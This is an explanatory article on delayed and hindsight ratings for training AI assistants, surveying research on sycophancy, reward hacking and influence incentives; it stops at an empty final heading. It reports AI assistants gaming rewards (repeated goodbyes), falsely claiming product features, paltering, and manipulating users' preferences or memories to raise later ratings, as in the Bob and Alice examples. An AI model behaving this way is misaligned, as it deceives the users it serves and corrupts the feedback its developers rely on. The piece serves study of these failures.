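# How an AI assistant could game delayed and retrospective ratings

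## What delayed ratings are and why anyone wants them

A delayed rating is a user's judgment of an AI assistant's answer, given perhaps a week or a month after the conversation. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on people's opinions of the answers, but people usually give those opinions before they have acted on an answer or found out whether it was true. Several researchers have therefore proposed asking later, when the user knows more.

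### How ratings train an assistant

A language model that has only learned to continue text has no particular tendency to be helpful. Developers train it to be helpful, first with examples of good answers and then with scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the scoring loop. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes some responses, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to give the kinds of response that scored well. Researchers call the trained model a policy, meaning a rule for choosing responses.

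People cannot read and score every response in a loop of that size. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings that people would give. In the usual arrangement people compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response a number $r$, and its training adjusts those numbers until

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

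fits the choices that people actually made. Equal numbers mean a coin toss, and a wide gap means near-certainty. The policy then trains against $r$, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Ratings can also come from ordinary users reacting to single messages, rather than from paid evaluators or comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a system at Meta that uses the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, with hearts over-represented, to estimate the probability that a response would get one. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

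In either arrangement, whatever the rater did not know when rating cannot reach the policy.

### What a first impression rewards

Suppose a user has a job offer from a smaller company at better pay and asks an assistant whether to accept it. The assistant answers, and the user taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is an immediate rating. The user knows how the answer reads but not how the job will go, so the rating is partly a forecast that the assistant has just helped to make.

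Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the problem formally. Write $z$ for the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, and $b(s \mid z)$ for the user's beliefs about what state $s$ the world is in. Write $U(s, z)$ for how well things can be expected to go, by the user's own preferences, if the world is in state $s$ and the user acts from state of mind $z$. An immediate rating then tracks what they call the foresight value:

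$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[\,U(s, z)\,]$$

This is an average over the worlds the user thinks likely. The state of mind $z$ appears in it twice. It belongs inside $U$, because a well-informed user makes better decisions. But it also sets the beliefs $b$, so an answer can raise $V$ by making the user more optimistic, without improving anything the user goes on to do. Suppose that six in ten moves of this kind work out. An answer that leaves the user believing "six in ten" will tend to get a lower rating than one that leaves the user believing "nine in ten", even though the job is the same.

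Sycophancy is telling users what they would like to hear, through flattery, agreement or unsupported confidence. In the best-known case, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One of the update's several changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

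OpenAI's checks before launch did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that tracked sycophancy, so it relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and released the update.

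The episode is suggestive but slightly muddy evidence about thumbs-up training, because OpenAI was giving an early assessment of its own mistake and had changed several things at once. The Meta experiment is cleaner. Han and colleagues compared three versions of a model that differed only in the weight on the heart-predicting reward, which was zero, 0.1 or 0.3. With real users, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the middle weight and by 28% at the highest. Scores on the helpfulness reward model fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively. The responses became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks. The team also found that their heart predictor was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, so training on it does very little to reward a model for getting the facts about a job offer right.

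OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the fault to having "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to revise the company's methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is the case for delayed ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reported, citing four OpenAI employees, that users in the A/B tests preferred the sycophantic version and were also more likely to return to it daily. Return visits don't measure what users thought of the advice, so this doesn't show that a delayed rating would have failed. But they are a signal from after the conversation, and they wrongly favoured the sycophantic version, as the thumbs ratings did.

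### Later in what sense?

"Asking later" can mean asking after time has passed or asking after the user has seen an outcome. In the job offer example, the user gets a message thirty days after the conversation asking how good the advice was, on a scale from 1 to 5. A user who took the job and started in the second week has some evidence of how it is turning out, but only from the first few weeks. A user who accepted but is still working out a notice period knows almost as little about the new job as before. Both give a delayed rating, but only the first gives a hindsight rating.

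| Kind of rating | Who rates | When | What the rater has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The user, or a paid evaluator | At the end of the conversation | The answer |
| Delayed | Usually the user | After a set time, such as 30 days | The answer, plus whatever has happened by then |
| Hindsight | The user, or an evaluator who learns the outcome | Once there is an outcome to see, however soon | The answer and the outcome of acting on it |
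| Simulated hindsight | A person, or a model playing the user | During training, with no real wait | The answer and an outcome that a model generated |

The rating window is the period between the conversation and the rating, and only what happens inside it can affect the score. The score is supposed to measure the user's true utility, meaning how well the user's situation really turned out.

Researchers simulate hindsight because real hindsight is slow and, for serious decisions, hard to justify, since it would mean letting people take bad jobs so that a chatbot can learn from the results. Liang and colleagues use a model, which they call a world model, to generate a plausible outcome of the user's decision, and the rater scores the conversation after seeing that outcome. The world model can work without seeing what the assistant told the user, so that an overly optimistic answer doesn't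 improve the simulated outcome. In their experiments, simulated hindsight removed much of the damage that immediate ratings did.

Real delayed ratings of chatbot conversations are scarce. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected some with a browser extension that eight people used for two weeks. The extension asked for a rating straight after a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and asked again when the user opened an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. It tracked nine topics, including jobs and careers, but 69% of the conversations were about homework. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of those 71 and fell in 32 of the 40.

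Some of the changes came from outcomes. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently describing a workplace policy to colleagues, and then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed. Other changes had less to do with results. Another participant said that the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the chatbot affirmed whatever she said, so her view changed without any new information about outcomes. A third raised his scores for relevance and accuracy after reading further on his topic. The researchers caution that a matching email does not prove that the user acted on the advice, so these are all delayed ratings, but an unknown share are hindsight ratings. The study had only eight participants, and trust was the only one of five rated qualities to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), so it is a fair illustration that ratings change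 over time but weak evidence that they fall.

It also matters who gives the rating. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, argues that sycophancy probably results from having the same person write the prompt and judge the answer. This is plausible in the job-offer example, where the user may already be hoping for a yes. But having a stranger rate the answer isn't clearly better. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) studied assistants that talk people through recipes and home repairs. Three annotators read transcripts afterwards and tried to rate them from the user's point of view. Their ratings agreed well with each other (a rank correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users' own ratings (0.24). An outside reader might likewise rate the job-offer conversation more consistently than the user would, but measure something different. Most proposals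 for delayed ratings keep the user as the rater, since the user is the one who finds out what happened.

### Does anyone train on them?

OpenAI and Meta have both written about the longer term, but in the documents discussed here neither reports training its assistant on users' delayed ratings. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment", and that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. This describes measurement, and OpenAI's earlier promise to weight long-term satisfaction did not explain how the company would collect that data or whether it would use it as a reward.

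Meta's researchers accounted for the longer term indirectly. Their reward was an immediate reaction, the heart emoji, which they chose partly because it predicted retention. A ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Han and colleagues suggest exploring retention and trust as signals, but warn that very long-term signals can be much harder to model. Liang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, the developers of deployed advice chatbots trained them only on users' immediate satisfaction.

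This evidence all dates from 2025 and covers few companies, so a developer may be training on delayed ratings without having announced it. On this evidence, though, the practice is only a proposal, and any account of what it would teach a policy has to rely on experiments, simulations and related cases.

### Gaming needs no plan

Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the measured reward without achieving what the measure stands for. A model can do this without intending to. In Meta's experiment, for example, users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The reward model learned this pattern. During training, the policy wrote four candidate responses at a time and was updated on the one the reward model scored highest, which favoured goodbyes. The share of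 responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8% in the most heavily optimised version. In some conversations, that version said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed gibberish. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Training made higher-scoring responses more common, which could happen without the model wanting hearts or knowing what a heart was. This selection is enough to produce gaming. A model that understood its rating scheme and set out to exploit it would be a further worry.

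Selection would work the same way on the thirty-day question. If a company trained an assistant on many thousands of those 1-to-5 scores, any habit of answering that went with a higher score a month later would become more common, whatever the reason. One reason would be that good advice led users to better jobs, and they noticed. But users would also have spent the month living with a decision the assistant helped them make, and may have talked to the assistant about it, so the score might rise even if the advice got no better.

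## What hindsight ratings have been shown to fix

The strongest evidence for asking for ratings later comes from *RLHS*, in which Liang and colleagues trained some shopping assistants on immediate ratings and others on hindsight ratings. The assistants trained on immediate ratings left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, while those trained on hindsight ratings left them somewhat better off. The argument for expecting this result applies to any advice that users act on before they learn how good it was.

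### Why an outcome is harder to exaggerate than a forecast

An immediate rating tracks the foresight value, which averages $U(s, z)$ over the user's own beliefs $b$. The hindsight value keeps the same $U$ but averages it over different odds:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[\,U(s, z)\,]$$

Here $P$ is the probability of each state of the world, regardless of what the user believes. These probabilities come from the world itself when users rate real outcomes, and from a world model in simulated hindsight. The user's state of mind $z$ still determines whether they accept the job offer, but it no longer determines the probabilities.

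Subtracting one value from the other gives the amount that an assistant can add by talk alone:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} - V_{\text{hindsight}} = \sum_s \,[\,b(s \mid z) - P(s)\,]\;U(s, z)$$

If the user's beliefs $b$ match the real odds, the difference is zero. If the answer makes good outcomes look more likely than they are, the difference is positive. An immediate rating includes this difference, but a hindsight rating doesn't.

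In the job offer example, suppose a move that works out is worth +1 to the user, a move that goes badly is worth −1, and staying is worth 0. The user accepts whenever accepting looks better than staying.

| Real chance that the job works out | Chance the user believes in after the answer | What the user does | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Accepts | +0.2 | +0.2 |
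| 0.6 | 0.9 | Accepts | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Declines | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Accepts | +0.8 | −0.4 |

If the job has a 0.6 chance of working out, the user accepts it whether or not the assistant exaggerates, so exaggerating only raises the immediate (foresight) rating. If the chance is 0.3, exaggerating persuades the user to make a bad decision, and the immediate rating is just as high. Training on foresight ratings would therefore favour exaggeration in both cases. Training on hindsight ratings would favour candour in the second case and be neutral in the first, so it would penalise false optimism only when it leads to a worse decision, rather than reward honesty in general.

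These values are averages over many users. A user who took the poor bet and got lucky will probably rate the bad advice highly, and one who got candid advice and had bad luck may rate it poorly. A single hindsight rating is therefore a noisy measure of the advice, and the advantage of hindsight appears only across many ratings. The rater also has to see enough of what happens afterwards. Liang and colleagues prove that, for an idealised rater, the error from stopping early shrinks as the observation period lengthens.

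All of this assumes that people who rate early are forecasting. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same assumption in a different setting, where evaluators compare unfinished sequences of steps. It argues that evaluators imagine how each sequence will continue and prefer the one with the more hopeful continuation, even when the steps so far are equally good. The preference can flip if they expect a bad continuation instead. The paper argues for this interpretation of ratings more than it tests it, but the interpretation fits what happened in the simulated shop.

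### Training the same assistant on two kinds of rating

In the main experiment, a customer has to choose among three products of one type, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant can see a table with the price of each product and eight of its features. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. The table can list a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified, so the assistant sometimes doesn't know the answer.

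A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the assistants of two shops, decided at each whether to buy a product, and then chose which shop had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. In the immediate version, the customer compared the shops on the conversations alone. In the version they call partial hindsight, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution.

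The assistant was Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta. The team trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. They then measured true utility on a scale from −1 to 1:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer who bought a product that lacked the required feature scored −1.
- A customer who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who found the best deal scored 1 and one who paid double scored 0.5.

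With immediate feedback, the average satisfaction rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, reached 0.97, while average true utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero on this scale, which makes it worse than buying nothing. An average of −0.71 therefore means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the one feature they had asked for.

With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was +0.18. On the original five-point scale, that rating is about 3.8, compared with about 4.9 without hindsight. Liang and colleagues describe the lower rating as still high, but it is more than a point lower, and a company choosing between the two assistants on satisfaction alone would have picked the harmful one. Partial hindsight made the assistant mildly useful instead of harmful, but its utility was far from 1, and many customers bought badly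 or paid too much.

The result also held with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. Immediate feedback gave a utility of −0.51, and partial hindsight gave +0.18. The damage from immediate feedback was significantly worse under PPO. One likely reason is that PPO keeps producing new responses and testing them against the reward model, which gives it more chances to find whatever the reward model overvalues. Hindsight also helped when the assistant's own, weaker model generated the outcomes (+0.12 with PPO), and the same pattern appeared when a newer model, Llama-3-8B, recommended restaurants and online courses.

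### What the assistant had learned to do

Most of the harm came from telling customers that products had features they lacked. Some of the same researchers later studied this more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the requested feature, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. They then recorded what Llama-3-8B told the customer before and after training on immediate feedback.

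Before training, the model's responses claimed that the feature was present in 20.9% of the cases where the table left it unspecified and 11.8% of the cases where the table listed it as absent. After training, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The team also estimated the model's "beliefs" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers about the feature. Those estimates had not become much more confused, but their connection to the model's claims had weakened, so the training seems to have reduced the model's tendency to report the information it had.

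The same study counted subtler tactics, including paltering, which means saying true things to mislead. An example is praising an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its risks. Paltering became both more common and more harmful after training. Its estimated effect on the customer's utility went from −0.49 to −0.89, a bigger loss than from unsupported claims.

An evaluator who checks a paltering answer sentence by sentence will find nothing false, but a customer who gets the television home can find out that it isn't 8K without knowing how the assistant created the wrong impression. The experiments in *Machine Bullshit* compare models before and after training on immediate feedback, though, so it's an inference that hindsight training would reduce paltering as well as outright false claims.

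There is some evidence that the benefit of hindsight training extends beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues tested the shopping-trained versions of Llama-3-8B on general benchmarks without any further training. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise made-up content, the original model got 57% of the question-answering items right, the version trained on immediate feedback got 50% and the hindsight version got 58%. On a set of hallucination tasks from another benchmark, TrustLLM, the original averaged 44%, the immediate-feedback version 43% and the hindsight version 50%. Some of these differences are small, but immediate feedback, which taught the model to oversell products, also seems to have made it slightly worse at telling fact from invention elsewhere, and hindsight training avoided that.

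Partial hindsight had its own failure. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks and couldn't see the prices. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained assistant told the customer that only option A met the requirement. The customer bought it, which scores about 0.81 by the utility formula, and paid $180 more than necessary. The later information would not have revealed this, because it covered only the dishwasher the customer bought. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that partial hindsight might still encourage an assistant to conceal prices. They also tried "oracle hindsight", which gives the rater all the information about the outcome, and found that ratings then aligned with utility, but real buyers hardly ever have that much information.

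### The test with human shoppers

Because a language model had played the customer throughout training, the team also ran a study with 200 people recruited online in the United States. The study used ten of the shopping scenarios. In each, ten people interacted with an assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten with one trained on partial hindsight. Both assistants were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

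Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the assistant about that feature, ask about the price or go straight to deciding whether to buy. The assistant's replies came from a prepared set. After deciding, the participant rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

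| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

In the first row, people who had just finished talking to the two assistants liked them about equally, so a developer with only immediate ratings could not have told which one was misleading its customers. Once the outcome was known, the misleading assistant's average rating fell by more than a point, while the hindsight-trained assistant's rating hardly moved. Liang and colleagues also found that immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained assistant, but found no significant correlation for the other. An honest assistant makes even immediate ratings more informative, because users have better information on which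 to base their forecasts.

Real people gave the hindsight-trained assistant almost the same immediate rating as its rival, whereas simulated customers rated it clearly lower. If the human result held more widely, a company could train an assistant to give better advice without getting lower immediate ratings. But the human study used a newer model than the main simulation, so the two sets of ratings aren't directly comparable.

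The p-value for the difference in utility (4 × 10⁻⁸) probably overstates the certainty. The tests treat the participants as independent, but everyone who met a given assistant in a given scenario saw replies from the same prepared set. One badly misleading reply could therefore lead to up to ten bad purchases. The hindsight-trained assistant also did consistently better when the team compared averages scenario by scenario, which is more reassuring, but ten scenarios is still a small sample of shopping, let alone of advice in general.

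The participants only tested the assistants, and all the ratings used to train them came from a language model. The study therefore shows that training on simulated hindsight can produce an assistant that people are happier with afterward, but it did not test training on the later ratings of a company's actual users.

### What other studies add

Liang and colleagues published the work in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. No one appears to have independently replicated the training result yet, and the closest follow-up, *Machine Bullshit*, reuses the same models and the same shop. Two other studies from 2026 measured people's ratings without training an assistant on them, and each is relevant to part of the argument.

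In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose a book under one of five conditions, some with a chatbot trying to persuade them, then rated their confidence that the book would suit them. Confidence was high in every condition and did not differ significantly between them. This is consistent with immediate ratings missing steering entirely, but also with the books the chatbot pushed being just as enjoyable as the others. A survey at the end of the session can't separate these explanations, but asking again after people had read the books might.

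*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) compared a chatbot that helped people set goals with a written questionnaire and a control group, and asked participants twice how likely they were to recommend what they had used. At first, the chatbot scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than the control group, a large effect. Two weeks later the gap was 0.32, and the overall difference among the three groups was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.075). This fall doesn't mean the help was bad, since the paper's main finding is that the chatbot helped people make progress on their goals. Ratings can fall over time because users have learned something about the advice or because a pleasant experience has faded, and a reward signal built from the later ratings would reflect both.

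### What the experiments held fixed

The experiments support a benefit from giving raters more information, but they involved hardly any delay. The median participant finished the whole study, including both ratings, in just under five minutes. An earlier abstract by Liang and colleagues had attributed the benefit to the hindsight gained by "simply delaying human feedback". The experimental setting was also simple in several other ways, any of which may not hold for a deployed assistant.

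- **The rater learned the truth about the outcome.** The experimenters told every buyer, correctly, whether the product met the requirement. A company would have to rely on users finding out for themselves and then reporting it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, looked for such reports in a database of real chats with commercial assistants. He identified 67 conversations about buying something, with 47 follow-up messages from users, and none of the messages reported a completed purchase. The sample is small, it belongs to the author's own company and an AI system did the coding without validation. Still, it suggests that outcomes rarely turn up in the chat unprompted, and that someone has to go and ask.

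- **There was one purchase with one requirement.** The product either had the feature or didn't, and the customer had either bought it or not. Real advice tends to come in pieces that people use selectively. A participant in the browser-extension study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues used a chatbot's travel itinerary to choose sights and hotels, rearranged the schedule and checked prices elsewhere. A rating of that trip would partly be a rating of his own changes. With a job offer it is harder still, since a new manager or a cut in the budget can decide how the job turns out.

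- **The second rating came minutes after the conversation.** Participants could still remember what the assistant had told them. In the browser-extension study, where the gap was much longer, the follow-up form showed users the original question and answer again. Gebreegziabher and colleagues concluded that re-rating depended on whether people could reconstruct what they had asked, which parts of the answer they had used and what had happened since. After thirty days a user without such a reminder may be rating a vague recollection.

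- **The rater's preferences stayed the same.** The experimenters assigned each participant a requirement, and it didn't change. The theory makes the same assumption, since one fixed set of preferences determines $U$ before and after the outcome. Someone who took the job for the pay may care more about the hours a month later. The later score then reflects a different standard from the one the user had when asking for advice, and it isn't obvious which standard the assistant should serve.

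- **The assistant had no contact with the rater in between.** In the theory the conversation ends at a fixed point, and after that the user acts and the world responds. In the human study the assistant likewise had nothing more to tell participants once they had decided. This protects the second rating, because the only new influence on the rater is the outcome itself. A user who talks to the same assistant every evening about the new job will give the thirty-day score after thirty more conversations.

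## Why a later rating can reward changing the rater

The argument for hindsight ratings assumes that only the user's information changes before the rating. If the user's priorities or beliefs about what else was possible also change, those changes affect the score. A policy can therefore raise a later rating by giving better advice or by changing the user's priorities or beliefs about the alternatives.

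### What goes into a later rating

Suppose the user who took the job answers the thirty-day question with a 4. Write $T$ for the day of the rating. The average score that the company collects from such users is roughly

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,J_T(\,M_T(o_{\le T}),\;A_T\,)\;\mid\;\text{the user answers}\,]$$

Here $o_{\le T}$ is everything that has happened up to day $T$, and $M_T$ is what the user has noticed and still remembers of it. $A_T$ is the set of alternatives the user has in mind, and $J_T$ is the standard by which the user judges on that day. This breakdown organises the argument and is not a result from the literature. It is useful because each part can change in the assistant's favour without the advice improving.

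| Part of the rating | A change that raises the score without better advice |
|---|---|
| Outcomes up to the rating date | The assistant favours a job with a signing bonus now and long hours from the third month |
| What the user noticed and remembers | The assistant keeps bringing up the good first week and never the bad second one |
| The user's standards on that date | A user who moved for the pay comes to care more about the friendly office |
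| The alternatives the user thinks of | The user comes to believe that the old employer was about to cut jobs |
| Which users answer | Users who regret the move stop opening the app and never see the question |

A measure of true utility would also count what happens after day $T$ and compare outcomes with what would really have happened if the user had declined. It would also need the right standard of judgment, which is the hardest part to specify. Some of the changes in the table can happen for good reasons. The old employer may really have been about to cut jobs, and a new job can teach people that they had undervalued pleasant colleagues.

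### A model in which the rater can change

The usual mathematical description of reinforcement learning has states of the world, actions that change them and a single fixed reward function. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a second kind of state, $\theta$, for everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. At each step the assistant takes an action $a$, which can change both the world $s$ and the person's mind $\theta$. The reward function $R_\theta$ depends on $\theta$, so the same event can be worth a different amount to the person after $\theta$ changes.

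Carroll and colleagues use $\theta$ for both beliefs and preferences, though they acknowledge that someone who has learned a new fact hasn't necessarily changed what they want. They combine the two because current methods for learning from human feedback also do. A score from 1 to 5 doesn't separate them either. Of the factors in the breakdown above, $s$ covers outcomes, and $\theta$ covers memory, standards and alternatives. The model leaves out users who don't answer.

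People also change without an assistant's influence, so the model compares each policy with an inaction policy, under which the assistant does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it makes the person's mind develop differently than it would under inaction. This definition includes accidental side effects, so it doesn't require an intention to influence anyone. The baseline is less clear for a chatbot, where "doing nothing" could mean a blank reply, a neutral one or no chatbot at all. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice and use it mainly for theoretical analysis.

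### Three ways to score the same month

Once the person can change, a company that wants to maximise "the user's reward" has to decide which version of the user to ask. Let an episode have $H$ steps, with the person starting in state of mind $\theta_0$ and ending in $\theta_H$. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are:

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

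$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The formulas differ only in the subscript on $\theta$. In the job offer example, real-time reward is like asking the user every evening how the day went and adding up the answers. Initial reward scores the whole month by what the user wanted when first asking for advice. Final reward scores the whole month, including its first day, by what the user thinks at the end.

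Final reward is attractive because people usually refine their views as they learn more. A thirty-day score is closer to final reward than to the other two. The nearest case in the paper is a user who gives a whole conversation one thumbs-up or thumbs-down after it ends. Carroll and colleagues suggest that even ordinary RLHF resembles final reward if each fragment of text counts as a step, because evaluators judge an answer after reading it has affected their state of mind. They admit that this stretches the idea of a changing preference.

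How well these formulas match real training also depends on simplifying assumptions. The system must have enough information to work out each rater's state of mind, people in the same state of mind must change in the same ways, and training must cover the range of people the system will meet later. If these assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mixture of judgments from many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect this mixture to create incentives to influence people too, but these would be much harder to analyse.

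### The man who learns to like conspiracy theories

The main example is a man named Bob, who at first wants nothing to do with conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, in which case he keeps or returns to his original views. The reward he assigns depends on whether he is judging with his original views or as a believer.

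| Who is judging | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob the believer | −100 | +100 |

Under real-time reward, the first act of influence scores −100 because original Bob experiences it. Each later act scores +100 because Bob is by then a believer. Over $H$ steps, constant influence scores $100H - 200$ and constant inaction scores $10H$. Under final reward, constant influence scores $100H$ because Bob is already a believer when he judges the steps, including the first.

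| Number of steps | Real-time: do nothing | Real-time: influence | Final: do nothing | Final: influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, the first act of influence scores 110 less than doing nothing, and each later act scores 90 more. It takes two later acts to make up that loss, so influence is optimal only when there are at least three steps. Under final reward, influence is optimal even with one step, because the act has already changed the person who scores it. The final-reward total leaves out Bob's original objection. If that objection were scored −1,000,000 instead of −100, influence would need thousands of steps to become optimal under real-time reward, but the final-reward figures would stay the same.

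A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if the ratings are right, Bob's later enjoyment outweighs his early distress. Carroll and colleagues respond that this assumes the earlier and later Bob rate on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Final reward can't be defended this way, because it never weighs the earlier Bob's ratings against the later Bob's.

They also give a more everyday example. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. But the assistant has learned in training that people are more satisfied when it soothes their health worries than when it nags them about their diet. So it soothes Alice and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. If asked after thirty days how good the assistant had been, she could sincerely give it a high score.

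Influence can raise a rating even if the rater doesn't come to like what the assistant did. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in an ordinary state of mind gives 5 points when left alone and 0 when influenced. In a more generous state, the person gives 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone in both states, but influence switches them into the generous one. They use this example to criticise real-time reward, but it counts at least as strongly against final reward. Leaving the person alone for three steps scores 15. Influencing them only on the last step scores 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, because the person then rates all three steps in the generous state. The best time for the influence is just before the rating, so an assistant might score better by being especially warm on the evening before the survey.

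### How far the verdict goes

Carroll and colleagues conclude that final reward, the idea behind delayed ratings, gives a system "carte blanche" for influence, because it ignores how people evaluated events before the people themselves changed. They consider it the most susceptible of the eight objectives they compare. But their conclusion applies to optimal policies in a model, and several things could weaken it in practice.

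Training may not find the optimal policy. Bob's system has two actions and a perfectly reliable effect, whereas an assistant's answers can vary in many ways and a thirty-day score is one noisy number for perhaps thirty conversations. Training might not detect a habit that made users slightly more forgiving, but it might also miss a slight improvement in the advice, so the noise doesn't obviously make honest behaviour more likely.

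If no policy can change how the person's mind develops, no objective creates an incentive to influence it, and final reward is just the judgment of someone who has learned more. The shopping experiments by Liang and colleagues came close to this, because the assistants had no contact with the raters between the purchase and the second rating. Even when influence is possible, it doesn't always increase the reward. If Bob would give −100 to everything once he became a believer, turning him into one would never be worthwhile under real-time or final reward.

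The verdict further assumes that influence is cheap, and a small change to Bob's example shows how much depends on this. Suppose an attempt to convert him works with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves him as he was, so that he scores the attempt at −100. With one step, the expected final reward of trying is

$$100p - 100(1 - p) = 200p - 100$$

Trying to persuade Bob has a higher expected rating than the 10 points for doing nothing only if $p$, the chance of success, is above 0.55, so a clumsy persuader does better by doing nothing. But if Bob doesn't notice failed attempts, he will give them the same 10 points as doing nothing, and trying raises the expected rating at any success rate above zero. Later ratings are therefore much better at deterring influence that users notice and resent than influence they don't notice.

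The results of the paper's five worked examples are more mixed than the phrase "carte blanche" suggests. The table below shows the best policy under each objective over several steps, with each person starting in their original state of mind.

| Example | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob doesn't want conspiracy content but would come to like it | Show it | Don't show it | Show it |
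| Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life | Leave him alone | Push him into it | Push him into it, then stop at the last step |
| A user can get news or clickbait | News, with clickbait at the last step | Clickbait | News |
| Diana is tired and doesn't want to exercise but would be glad afterwards | Nudge her | Leave her alone | Nudge her |
| Charlie drinks too little water, and anxiety would make him drink more | Leave him alone | Make him somewhat anxious | Leave him alone |

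Carroll and colleagues judge the final-reward policies undesirable for Bob and Derek, acceptable for the news reader, roughly acceptable for Charlie, and hard to assess for Diana. Initial reward also produces two undesirable results, and real-time reward produces one. The team warns that these labels are judgment calls and describes the examples as proofs that failures exist. Five invented cases can't show how often influencing users would increase a real assistant's reward, but in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), Carroll's team reported some manipulation after training a model on users' thumbs-up.

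Derek's rating depends heavily on his state of mind when he gives it. The policy that earns the highest final reward pushes him to be a poet until the last step and then stops, probably because stopping returns him to the state of mind in which poetry is still his great ambition. He then looks back with approval on a period when he was miserable. A single rating at the end can miss that misery even if the rater is sincere.

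### Approval after the fact

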